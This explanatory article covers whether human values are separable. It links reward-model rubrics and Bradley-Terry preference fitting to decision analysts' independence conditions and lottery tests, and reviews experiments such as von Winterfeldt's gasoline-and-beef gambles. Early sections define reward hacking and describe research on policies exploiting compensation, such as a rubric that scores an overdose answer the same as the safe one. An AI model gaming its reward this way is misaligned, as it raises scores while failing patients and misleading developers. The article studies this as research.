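# Reward models, separable human values and tests of independence

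## What does it mean for values to be separable?

Values are separable when the worth of one quality does not depend on which other qualities come with it. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that are better in some respects and worse in others, have studied this property since the 1960s because it lets them judge each quality on its own and add up the results. Developers of AI systems now similarly score several qualities of an answer one at a time, add the scores, and train the system to raise the total, but adding the scores is sound only if the values are separable.

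*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate, which neutralises acid, to give a 50-year-old man in the first four hours. He weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acid blood. The usual formula multiplies the shortage of base in his blood by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast has its own risks.

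The checklist for this question has seven weighted criteria, which the table applies to two invented answers. The first computes the 780, cites the patient's values, notes that the shortage signals severe acidosis needing careful treatment, and then recommends the full 780 without mentioning overcorrection. The second recommends about 150 over four hours, explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrecting, and contains nothing else.

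| Criterion | Weight | Answer recommending 780 | Answer recommending 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the shortage of base | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | −1 | 0 |
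| Total | | 9 | 9 |

An answer with five times the recommended dose ties with the correct one. Better weights would help. In the training runs that added up points, Gunjal and colleagues instead used one weight per category (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall), and with those weights the safe answer wins by 2.6 to 2.0. But because the points are added, under any fixed weights citing the patient's values earns the same credit whether the answer gives a safe dose or an overdose.

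An attribute is one quality by which someone judges an outcome or an answer, such as accuracy, safety or price. A rubric is a checklist of written criteria, usually weighted, that a judge model (a second language model) uses to score an answer. A reward model assigns a number to an AI system's output, and training adjusts the system to raise that number. A rubric and its judge together act as a reward model. The policy is the AI system being trained. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure falls or stays the same.

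One possible route to reward hacking is compensation, which means making up for a failure on one attribute with points earned on others. The overdose answer in the table does this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether policies learn to exploit compensation. It includes a longer rubric, with 32 criteria worth 233 points, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. An answer earns 8 points for repeating the patient's statement that the pains followed the accident, and 10 for listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care.

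### From comparisons to a reward

Many reward models use no checklist. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a model to thousands of such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Its statistical core is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every answer has a score r and that the scores govern the choices:

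log [ P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. If the two rewards are equal, annotators split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the choices annotators actually made are as probable as possible. Only the gap between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities the same.

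In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste as attributes that go into a reward model's single score. The Bradley-Terry formula relates that score to people's choices but doesn't specify how the attributes combine to produce it. They might add, multiply, or interact in some way that nobody has written down.

A policy draws its answers at random, and training adjusts the probabilities to raise the average reward. In decision-theoretic terms, the policy is a gamble over answers, and its average reward is an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. So a reward model has to rank gambles correctly as well as individual answers, which is a stricter requirement than ranking answers alone.

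The usual justification for representing preferences with one number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, doubts that annotators satisfy the axioms, since their preferences change over time and depend on how an interface displays the options. That worry is serious but distinct from the question of separability, because even a person with perfectly consistent preferences may have a utility function that does not split into separate parts.

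### Linear, additive, additively independent

People who say that a reward "just adds things up" may mean any of three claims, and the claims differ in strength.

Separable values do not have to be linear. A total is linear if each additional unit of an attribute adds the same amount. If a medical answer lists warning signs, for example, the tenth sign would have to add as much as the first, but hardly anyone values warning signs that way.

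A total is additive if it is a sum of one function per attribute:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

An additive model can use a nonlinear function for each attribute. The first warning sign can add ten points and the tenth almost none, as long as these amounts are the same whether the dose is right or wrong. Additivity is therefore a weaker condition than linearity. For yes-or-no criteria the two are equivalent, because a straight line can always be drawn through two points. A critic who calls a rubric's weighted sum "too linear" is usually objecting to its additivity.

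Additive independence holds when preferences between gambles depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes are paired. Comparing it with two weaker conditions shows what it adds.

Preferential independence is the weakest of the independence conditions. It holds when the ranking of outcomes that differ only in some attributes does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Someone who prefers the more accurate of two answers, whether both are polite or both are rude, treats accuracy as preferentially independent of tone. *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (von Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) gives a counterexample in which a driver may prefer a large car to a small one if both have power steering, but the small one if neither does.

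Preferential independence can hold for each attribute alone and still fail for pairs. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer ranked places to live near a large city by their own preferences. They always preferred a farm to a flat, a short drive to a long one, and a fast train nearby to none. They ranked a farm an hour's drive from work above a flat twenty minutes away if there was a train nearby, but below it if there wasn't. Because the trade-off between home and drive depended on the train, adding up separate scores for each attribute can't reproduce their ranking. With three or more attributes, an additive ranking requires every group of attributes to be preferentially independent of the others.

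With only two attributes, even that is not enough, and the trade-offs between them must also be consistent across the whole range. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives an example where they are not. A buyer who gets a house cheaply has money left for parties and welcomes the extra space, but for a buyer who has spent everything on the house, extra space means more floor to clean. Morton argues that it makes no sense to award points for space without knowing the price.

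Utility independence extends the same idea to gambles. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, money is utility independent of health for a person who would take the same bets on money whether ill or well. Utility independence fails for someone who prefers an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50 to a sure $15 when they have a new colour television to soften a loss, but prefers the $15 when they don't. They prefer more money to less in both situations, so preferential independence still holds, but their attitude to risk changes.

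Additive independence is an even stricter condition. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer illustrate it with two coin flips. In the first, heads wins a new Porsche and $4,000, and tails wins an old Volkswagen and very little money. In the second, heads wins the Porsche and the small sum, and tails wins the Volkswagen and the $4,000. Each car and each sum of money has a 50% chance in both flips, so a person whose preferences satisfy additive independence must be indifferent between them. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer expected most people to prefer the second flip, which avoids the risk of getting the old Volkswagen with very little money.

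Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence, but the converses do not hold. All three are unrelated to statistical independence. For example, accurate answers may tend to be long even if accuracy is equally valuable at every length.

One of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms is also called independence. It helps justify adding utilities, weighted by probability, across the possible prizes of a gamble, but it gives no reason to add up the values of an answer's attributes. A person receives only one of the prizes, so the ones he doesn't get cannot make it better or worse. An answer's attributes all arrive together, so one can change the value of another.

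### Health and wealth

In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, first presented in 1995, Bacchus and Grove (2013) use an example to distinguish these conditions. An agent assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone, and 0 to neither. Health is utility independent of wealth here because, whether rich or poor, the agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of health. Wealth is likewise utility independent of health.

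In one gamble, all four outcomes have probability ¼, so the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. In another, the agent has an even chance of getting both goods or neither, so the expected utility is (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so an agent with additively independent preferences would be indifferent between them. This agent prefers the second. Analysts also use pairs of gambles with this structure to test for interaction.

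Yet the same agent's ranking of sure outcomes is additive. If health is worth 2 points and wealth 1 point, the totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put the four outcomes in the right order. The agent's choices among sure outcomes alone would therefore reveal no problem with the points system.

For example, a person's utility might be xy, where x and y are attributes that are always positive. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two numbers is larger, and log(xy) = log x + log y, so the sum of the logarithms ranks every sure outcome exactly as the product does. The person's preferences over sure outcomes are therefore additive once each attribute is scored by its logarithm.

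Maximising the product of two attributes and maximising the sum of their logarithms lead to the same choices between certain outcomes, but can lead to different choices between gambles. Suppose each attribute is either 1 or 10. An even chance of (10, 10) or (1, 1) has an expected product of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, while an even chance of (10, 1) or (1, 10) has an expected product of 10. The expected sum of base-ten logarithms is 1 for both gambles. A person who maximises the expected product therefore prefers the first gamble, while a person who maximises the expected sum of logarithms is indifferent. Taking logarithms keeps the order of outcomes but changes the gaps between them, and expected utility depends on those gaps. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer state the general rule that additivity for gambles guarantees additivity under certainty, but not the reverse.

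The health-and-wealth agent is a case of this. Adding 1 to each of its four utilities changes no preference and makes them 6, 3, 2 and 1. Six is three times two, so the agent is multiplying the values of health and wealth. Bacchus and Grove cite a theorem that explains why. If every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest, the utility function must be either a sum, or a product plus a constant.

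Measures of value used in practice often multiply their components. Health economists, for example, measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of a life by a factor for its quality. Morton argues that a weighted sum would be absurd here, because an extension of zero length is worth nothing however good the health. His argument is strongest at zero, where the logarithm is undefined. When length and quality are both positive, a sum of their logarithms would rank lives correctly if outcomes were certain, and would go wrong only when they were uncertain.

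### Complements and substitutes

Two attributes are complements if having one raises the worth of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. For yes-or-no attributes, we can tell which by calculating the interaction contrast, which is the score with both attributes, minus the two scores with only one, plus the score with neither. A positive contrast means the attributes are complements, a negative one means they are substitutes, and zero means the scores are additive. For health and wealth the contrast is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, so Bacchus and Grove's agent treats them as complements and prefers gambles that deliver them together. Anyone who prefers the coin flip that gives either the Porsche or the $4,000, but not both, treats car and money as substitutes.

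A ranking of sure outcomes cannot show whether two goods are complements, substitutes or independent, because that depends on the gaps between utilities. Suppose health alone has a utility of 2, wealth alone 1 and neither 0. Any utility above 2 for having both gives the same ranking, but the goods are complements if it is 5, independent if it is 3 and substitutes if it is 2.5.

It therefore matters where the gaps come from. Utility theory derives them from choices between gambles. Morton describes another tradition, in which the scores should reflect strength of preference. On a hot day, for example, a thirsty person may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to nothing. Bradley-Terry derives the gaps from how often annotators choose one answer over another. If they choose it 99 times in 100, the fitted gap is about 4.6, whether the losing answer would kill a patient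 or only contains an obvious spelling mistake. The three methods may give different gaps, but training averages the Bradley-Terry scores as if they had come from gambles.

The bicarbonate rubric contains both kinds of interaction. Applying the formula and showing the calculation look like substitutes, because an answer that writes out 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 has already applied the formula, so the rubric counts much of the same work twice. Citing the patient's weight and blood values looks like a complement to giving the right dose, because those details are worth more when they support a sound recommendation.

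A weighted sum cannot represent either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that the expected reward under such a sum is itself a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each criterion. Suppose one policy gives both the right dose and the patient's values half the time, and neither the other half. A second policy gives only the right dose half the time, and the patient's values with a wrong dose the other half. With weights of 5 for the dose and 3 for the values, both policies average 4 points. A doctor might well care which policy she was consulting, but both would get the same average reward in training.

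## How do decision analysts test whether attributes interact?

Decision analysts test whether attributes interact by asking people to choose between policies, usually after some simpler questions. For example, if a doctor prefers a policy that gives the right dose and the patient's values together to one that gives them separately, the two attributes interact for her.

### The lottery test

Decision analysts call a gamble with stated probabilities a lottery. To test two attributes, the analyst picks a good and a bad level of each, keeps everything else fixed, and offers a choice:

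- Lottery A: an even chance of (best, best) or (worst, worst)
- Lottery B: an even chance of (best, worst) or (worst, best)

Someone who prefers A treats the attributes as complements, and someone who prefers B treats them as substitutes. Indifference supports additive independence. To see why, subtract one expected utility from the other:

EU(A) − EU(B) = ½ [u(best, best) − u(best, worst) − u(worst, best) + u(worst, worst)]

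The bracket is the interaction contrast, so a single choice shows whether it is positive or negative, without the person having to put a number on any outcome. To measure its size, the analyst can vary the chance of (best, best) in lottery A until the person is indifferent between the lotteries. If (best, best) has utility 1, (worst, worst) has utility 0, and the person is indifferent at probability p, the contrast is 1 − 2p.

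Indifference in a single test is weak evidence of additive independence. Suppose two attributes each have levels 0, 1 and 2, and a person's utility is the sum of the levels except at (1, 1), which is worth 3 instead of 2. This person is indifferent between the test's two lotteries when they use levels 0 and 2, but not when they use levels 0 and 1. Additive independence requires indifference at all levels, so the analyst repeats the test at other levels.

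Von Winterfeldt and Fischer also give a version of the test for many attributes. The analyst writes down a lottery with several equally likely outcomes and shuffles each attribute's levels among them. Every level keeps its probability, so a person whose preferences are additively independent should be indifferent between the original lottery and the shuffled one. They warn that such tests can rule out a model but never prove it, because the condition covers infinitely many cases. They also recommend choices that are easy to judge, so that a violation reflects the person's preferences rather than a mistake.

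### Checking the weaker conditions

Analysts usually start with preferential and utility independence, which they can check without gambles on two attributes at once.

To check whether a pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest, the analyst sets the remaining attributes at poor levels and asks how much of one attribute in the pair the person would give up for a stated gain in the other. She then sets the remaining attributes at good levels and asks again. If the answer changes, the pair is not preferentially independent of the rest.

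Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes these checks at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering consultancy whose managers wanted to quantify the firm's objectives. He worked first with Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of its affiliates, and they considered splitting pay rises into three attributes, for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. The split failed the check. The managers cared about fairness between the groups, so the amount of retained earnings it seemed reasonable to give up for the candidates' pay depended on how much the other two groups were getting. Keeney and Nair went back to a single attribute for pay rises and left the managers to keep fairness in mind when they judged it.

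Overlapping attributes caused other problems at the firm. The planning committee dropped "ability to attract shareholder investment" because other attributes already covered it. Base pay and incentive pay also overlapped slightly, but after much checking Keeney and Nair accepted independence as a reasonable approximation, a kind of judgement analysts often make.

To test utility independence, the analyst asks about gambles on one attribute while holding the others fixed. The person gives a certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find as good as the gamble. Nair, for example, considered retained earnings of 2% of fees as good as an even chance of 0% or 8%. The analyst then changes the fixed levels of the other attributes and repeats the question. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, showed that the certainty equivalent stays the same if the attribute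 is utility independent of the others. If Nair's 2% had become 3% when pay rises were generous, retained earnings would have failed the test.

Von Winterfeldt and Fischer describe how an analyst can still help someone whose preferences fail some of these checks. If only money is preferentially independent of everything else, the analyst can replace each option with an equally good one, so that the replacements differ only in money, and then compare the amounts. If each attribute passes by itself but groups of attributes do not, the analyst can at least discard any option that another one beats on every attribute.

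### A sum or a product

If enough of the checks succeed, only two forms of utility function are left. Ralph Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) established this result. With three or more attributes, the analyst picks one of them, say cost. Cost together with each other attribute in turn must be preferentially independent of the rest, and cost alone must be utility independent of the rest. For n attributes this makes n checks, of which only one involves gambles. If they all hold, utility is either additive,

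u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or multiplicative,

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Here u and each uᵢ run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and every other attribute at its worst. K measures the interaction and is always greater than −1. In the multiplicative form, it is not zero.

With only two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other. Keeney had proved this case in 1971, and the argument is short. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0. Let a(x) be the utility of level x of the first attribute when the second is at its worst, and b(y) the utility of level y of the second when the first is at its worst. Utility independence means that a change in y can only stretch or shift the utility scale for x, so u(x, y) = b(y) + f(y)a(x) for some function f. The same reasoning with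 the attributes swapped gives u(x, y) = a(x) + g(x)b(y). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

[f(y) − 1] / b(y) = [g(x) − 1] / a(x)

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x, so both must equal a constant, which is K. Substituting it back gives

u(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + K a(x) b(y)

All of the interaction is in the last term.

Suppose an accurate but unclear answer has a utility of 0.4, a clear but inaccurate one 0.3, and an answer with both qualities 1. Then k₁ = 0.4 and k₂ = 0.3. At the best outcome every u in the formula equals 1, so

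1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)(1 + 0.3K) = 1 + 0.7K + 0.12K²

which gives K = 2.5. Lottery A is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 and lottery B is worth (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35. This person prefers A, so accuracy and clarity are complements. If the constants had been 0.7 and 0.6, lottery B would have been worth 0.65, K would have been about −0.71, and the attributes would have been substitutes.

The analyst can therefore test for interaction by checking whether the constants sum to 1. If they do, K is zero and utility is additive. A sum below 1 means the attributes are complements, and a sum above 1 means they are substitutes. For this to work, the analyst has to measure the constants without forcing them to sum to 1.

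At Woodward-Clyde, Keeney asked Nair to compare two options. The first was the best level of retained earnings with the other nine attributes at their worst. The second was a lottery that gave the best level of all ten attributes with some probability, and otherwise the worst level of all ten. Nair was indifferent at a probability of 0.67, which was therefore the constant for retained earnings. Trade-offs between attributes then fixed the other nine constants, and the ten summed to 4.505, which put K close to its lower limit of −1. A negative K means that the attributes are substitutes, although Keeney called this complementarity. The planning committee explained that a firm with high retained earnings can use them to take care of its other goals later, which also fits substitutes.

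That explanation was weaker over longer periods, because a firm can tolerate one bad year more easily than several. When Nair considered a single year, his answer for retained earnings was 0.75 instead of 0.67. So the measured interaction depended partly on how long the outcome would last.

In 1972 the same firm had used an additive score with weights that summed to 1 by design, which amounts to assuming in advance that K is zero. Keeney criticized the score partly because it gave no way to investigate overlap among the objectives.

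Keeney (1973) also applied his theorem to a large public decision, the development of Mexico City's airports. He did the study for Mexico's Ministry of Public Works to help it choose a strategy for the rest of the twentieth century. The analysis included probability distributions for each strategy's outcomes and a utility function over six attributes: cost, safety, capacity, noise, social disruption and the time people needed to reach the airport. With six attributes, the theorem requires five checks on trade-offs and one on gambles. Keeney argued that decision makers could reasonably be expected to answer the questions used in these checks, since each involves either a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery on one.

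The theorem also simplifies the lottery test. When its conditions hold, a single K determines the interaction at every level, so indifference at one pair of good and bad levels is enough to show that utility is additive.

### Two trade-offs instead of a gamble

Even a single lottery on two attributes can be hard to think about. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) proposes using trade-off judgements instead. Once an analyst has established the multiplicative model, two of these judgements are enough to determine whether it is additive, however many attributes there are. Two are enough because the only open question is whether K is zero.

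Keeney's formula shows how a pair of trade-offs can answer it. Suppose the analyst has found the middle level of accuracy, whose utility is halfway between the worst and the best. She then asks two questions:

1. Accuracy is at its worst and clarity at its best. How far would you let clarity fall to raise accuracy to the middle level?
2. Accuracy is at the middle level and clarity at its best. How far would you let clarity fall to raise accuracy to its best?

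If utility is additive, both gains in accuracy are worth the same, so the person names the same level of clarity both times. With the constants 0.4 and 0.3 and K = 2.5, the person would let the utility of clarity fall from 1 to 0.22 in exchange for the lower half of the accuracy scale, but only to 0.42 for the upper half, because clarity is worth more to them when the answer is more accurate.

Although neither question involves chance, attitudes to risk can affect the result because the analyst needs a gamble over accuracy levels to find the middle one.

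### Letting small groups interact

The multiplicative form has only one K, so either all pairs of attributes are complements or all pairs are substitutes. The bicarbonate rubric seems to contain both kinds of pair, which neither a sum nor Keeney's product can represent.

A generalized additive model can. It divides the attributes into small groups, lets them interact freely within each group, and adds up the groups' scores. The groups may overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, give the simplest example:

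u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃)

In a medical answer, x₂ might be the dose, x₁ whether the answer cites the patient's values, and x₃ whether it explains why the dose is only partial. In this model, the dose can change how much the other two attributes are worth, but at a given dose those two cannot change each other's worth.

To test this model, the analyst fixes the dose and runs the lottery test on the other two attributes. She asks the person to choose between a lottery with an even chance of both or neither and a lottery with an even chance of one or the other, and repeats the choice at each dose. Indifference at every dose supports the model. Peter Fishburn, the decision theorist who introduced these models, proved more generally that a utility function has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination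 of levels within each group. If each group contains only one attribute, this condition is ordinary additive independence.

The drawback is that a single group's score means nothing by itself, because adding any function of the dose to u₁ and subtracting it from u₂ leaves every total unchanged. In an example from Braziunas and Boutilier, u₁ gives one combination 10 and another 5, and after such a shift it gives them 5 and 10. The person's preferences are the same in both versions, so an analyst can't infer them from one group's scores.

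Fishburn's solution was to build the model from the utilities of complete outcomes. The analyst picks a default level for each attribute, written here as d₁ and d₃, and calculates

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u(x₁, x₂, d₃) + u(d₁, x₂, x₃) − u(d₁, x₂, d₃)

The last term removes what the first two count twice. Each term is now the utility of an outcome that a person could imagine and judge. Complete outcomes get unwieldy when there are many attributes, so Braziunas and Boutilier ask mostly about one group at a time. They hold the other attributes in any overlapping groups at their defaults. They tried the method on a problem with 26 variables, and it was fast enough to use in a live session. It requires someone to decide beforehand which attributes belong together.

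### Risk attitude or interaction?

The main weakness of the lottery test is that someone may prefer lottery B simply because it is safer.

Suppose a person values an outcome at (x₁ + x₂)/2, where the attributes x₁ and x₂ are each either 0 or 1. Raising either attribute from 0 to 1 adds ½ to the value, whatever the other one is, so the attributes don't interact in the person's values. But the person dislikes risk, and their utility is the square root of the value. Lottery A gives an even chance that both attributes are 1 or both are 0, so its expected utility is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50. Lottery B always gives one attribute of 1 and one of 0, so the value is ½ for certain and the utility is √½, or about 0.71. The person prefers B because they dislike risk, but an analyst who used only the lottery test would conclude that the attributes are substitutes.

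The same explanation may apply to the choice most people are expected to make between the Porsche and Volkswagen gambles. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer themselves attribute that choice to a dislike of variance.

Risk attitude can also hide an interaction. Suppose someone values an outcome at xy, where x and y are the positive levels of two attributes, and their utility is the logarithm of that value. Their utility is then log x + log y, so they are indifferent in every lottery test, even though raising one attribute adds more value when the other is higher.

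Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, has a more practical example. An investor receives x dollars this year and y dollars next year. She values the payments at x + βy, where β is the discount for waiting, and has an exponential utility function for that total:

u(x, y) = −e^(−γ(x + βy)) = −e^(−γx) · e^(−γβy)

where γ measures her aversion to risk. Her value function is a sum, but her utility function is a product. The multiplicative form fits her perfectly, with a negative K, even though a dollar next year always adds β to her total. The two-trade-off condition would not reveal the difference either, because it also tests whether K is zero.

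To separate the two, an analyst needs a measure of value that does not come from gambles. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain the usual choice, a measurable value function, in which differences between values represent strength of preference. In one of their examples, a young doctor choosing where to work rates San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. These ratings rank the cities and also show that moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

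With such a scale, the analyst can test for interaction without mentioning chance. She asks whether an improvement in one attribute is equally large whatever the levels of the others, a condition called difference independence. The person with the square-root utility meets this condition, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1 always adds ½ to overall value. The analyst then measures risk attitude separately, using gambles on overall value. This person would accept a sure value of ¼ in place of an even chance of 0 or 1. Abbas points out that the value function and the utility function over value together determine the person's attitude to risk on every attribute, so the analyst doesn't need to make any further assessments.

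The distinction matters when someone wants to fix an additive score. If the only problem is risk attitude, they can keep the sum and apply a curve, such as a square root, to the total. No curve can make the sum reproduce a ranking like the one of farms and flats, in which the trade-off between two attributes changes with a third. In both cases, though, the plain sum is wrong for choosing between gambles. If a risk-averse person prefers lottery B, a reward that scores the two lotteries equally misrepresents that preference.

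Difference independence can fail even when preferential independence holds. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a factor for consumption. Adding the logarithms of these three factors ranks lives correctly, yet this person values an improvement in health more when life is longer.

This causes trouble when an analyst asks what quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, but in the additive function that ranks lives correctly, the halfway point is about 0.45, because that function uses logarithms. To find it, the person would have to imagine having 50 years to live and choose a quality level such that they would give up as many of those years to go from 0.2 to that level as to go from that level to 1. Smith and Dyer say that almost no one does this in practice. Analysts ask for the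 halfway point directly and add up the answers, which is correct only if difference independence holds.

The resulting errors can be large. Suppose an analyst puts this person's scores for quality and length on scales from 0 to 1, with 50 years as the longest life, and adds them with equal weights. Two years in perfect health score 0.60, and eighteen years at a quality of 0.5 score 0.49. But if consumption is the same in both, the person values the eighteen years one and a half times as much as the two years.

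Some economists and decision theorists reject the idea of strength of preference, arguing that no choice, real or hypothetical, could show that one improvement is bigger than another. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that if someone asked him to compare two improvements, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." Dyer replies that, in his experience, people are quite willing to make such comparisons.

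Smith prefers to measure improvements in money. If the young doctor is indifferent between a $100,000 job in Los Angeles and an equally prestigious $120,000 job in Ann Arbor, after adjusting for the cost of living, then living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 to her. An analyst can add up such amounts if they do not depend on her salary or on the job's prestige. This condition is again difference independence, plus the assumption that every dollar is worth the same to her. A doctor who would pay more to live in San Francisco as her salary rose would violate it.

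## What do the tests find when people take them?

Most people who take the lottery test fail it. They prefer a gamble that is sure to give them one of two prizes over a gamble that gives them both or neither, even though each prize has the same chance in both gambles. They may choose this way because they treat the prizes as substitutes or because they dislike risk. The evidence comes mainly from small experiments on consumer goods, with some on health and much less on moral judgement.

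### Gasoline and ground beef

Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, offered 18 students and staff at the University of Southern California coin-flip gambles for gasoline and ground beef. He chose these goods because people's preferences for them are partly similar. Choices between football stadium seats would reveal little about personal preferences, since nearly everyone agrees on which seats have the best view, and results about coffee would not generalise because hardly anyone agrees on how much milk and sugar to add.

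One pair of gambles looked like this:

- Balanced: heads wins 16 gallons of gasoline, tails wins 10 pounds of beef.
- Unbalanced: heads wins nothing, tails wins both.

A person whose preferences satisfy additive independence would be indifferent between them.

Participants judged 45 pairs of gambles in one session and the same 45 again within two days. For each pair, they marked the gamble they preferred, rated from 0 to 100 how strong that preference was, and stated a sum of money they considered as good as each gamble. They knew that von Winterfeldt would play some of the gambles for real afterwards. The three kinds of answer mostly agreed. People gave the gamble they preferred a lower cash value than the other gamble in only 1.9% of pairs.

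Nine of the 45 pairs tested additive independence directly. In three of these, the amount of beef was the same for heads and tails, so the two gambles differed only in which side of the coin won the gasoline. As expected, participants were indifferent in all but two of 108 responses. In the other six, the amount of beef depended on the coin toss. These six were three pairs, each in two mirror-image versions, so each cell below has two figures.

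| Possible amounts of beef | Preferred balanced | Indifferent | Preferred unbalanced | Extra cash value of balanced gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 pounds | 83%, 72% | 14%, 18% | 3%, 10% | $0.75, $0.57 |
| 5 or 10 pounds | 59%, 53% | 22%, 22% | 19%, 25% | $0.90, $0.83 |
| 0 or 10 pounds | 81%, 78% | 8%, 19% | 11%, 3% | $1.23, $1.36 |

Overall, about 71% of these responses favoured the balanced gamble and 12% the unbalanced one. The majority was smallest when both gambles guaranteed at least 5 pounds of beef.

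The pattern also held for most individuals. Fifteen of the 18 put a higher cash value, on average, on the balanced gambles. Two did the reverse, and one man was indifferent in all 90 judgements. He had noticed how von Winterfeldt constructed the pairs and worked out the expected market value of each gamble, because he thought the stakes were too small to matter. When von Winterfeldt multiplied all the amounts by ten, he too preferred the balanced gambles.

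These choices do not look like mistakes. Participants explained that they would rather win something either way than win a lot or nothing, and they kept their choices after von Winterfeldt pointed out that the chances were the same. In the second session he also had six of them compare the gasoline gambles and the beef gambles separately before comparing the combined ones. If people had failed the test because they overlooked the equal chances, this should have helped, but it made no systematic difference.

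### Substitutes or aversion to risk?

Participants also put cash values on sure amounts of gasoline, beef, and the two together, which gave von Winterfeldt a rough measure of value that did not come from gambles. Eight of them valued the bundles within about a dollar of the sum of the separate values. The gap between a participant's bundle values and that sum was almost unrelated to how strongly they preferred balanced gambles (the correlation was −0.03). Von Winterfeldt concluded that the preference for balance did not come from an interaction between gasoline and beef.

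Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain it well either. Six participants liked risk when only gasoline was at stake, valuing an even chance of 16 gallons or nothing at more than 9 sure gallons. At least four of them must have been among the 15 who preferred the balanced gambles. Across all participants, aversion to risk on gasoline went with a stronger preference for balance (a correlation of 0.41), but aversion to risk on beef went with a slightly weaker one (−0.20). Correlations from 18 people are very uncertain, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause, though it does count against the idea that the two goods are complements.

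Some goods are obviously complements, such as the pair of shoes in von Winterfeldt's example. Presumably anyone would take an even chance of both shoes or neither over an even chance of the left shoe or the right one. Von Winterfeldt expected his result to apply only to goods that people value separately and can easily trade for money. That makes it stronger evidence against additive independence, which gasoline and beef should have satisfied easily.

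### A failure of expected utility

The same experiment tested the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns the possible outcomes of a gamble rather than the attributes of a single outcome. Each participant first named an amount of gasoline that was as good as 10 pounds of beef. Von Winterfeldt then offered two gambles with the same prize for tails. One gave the beef for heads, and the other the matching amount of gasoline. The axiom implies that the participant should be indifferent between the two gambles.

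To measure violations, he took two gambles that should have been equally good and calculated the gap between their cash values. The average gap was $1.13 in the tests of independence between goods and $1.03 in the tests of the axiom that justifies expected utility. The difference between these averages was not statistically significant. By this measure, people violated the axiom about as badly as they violated independence between goods.

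However, the two sets of failures had different causes. The violations of the axiom came largely from a bias towards whichever option contained an amount that the participant had set. The clearest example involves only gasoline. Participants named a sure amount of gasoline that was as good as an even chance of 16 gallons or nothing. When they later saw the same two options, they should have been indifferent, but 80% of responses favoured the sure amount. No assumption about independence could explain this result, because the choice had not changed.

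Von Winterfeldt considered two explanations. The first was that people start from an obvious number, such as the average winnings of 8 gallons, and adjust it too little. A cautious person would then name too large a sure amount and later prefer it to the gamble. But a person who likes risk would name too small an amount and later prefer the gamble, so this can't be the whole explanation. The second was that when two options seem equal, people pick the one that has more of what they care about most, such as certainty. When he asked participants about the inconsistency, several said they had matched the amounts badly.

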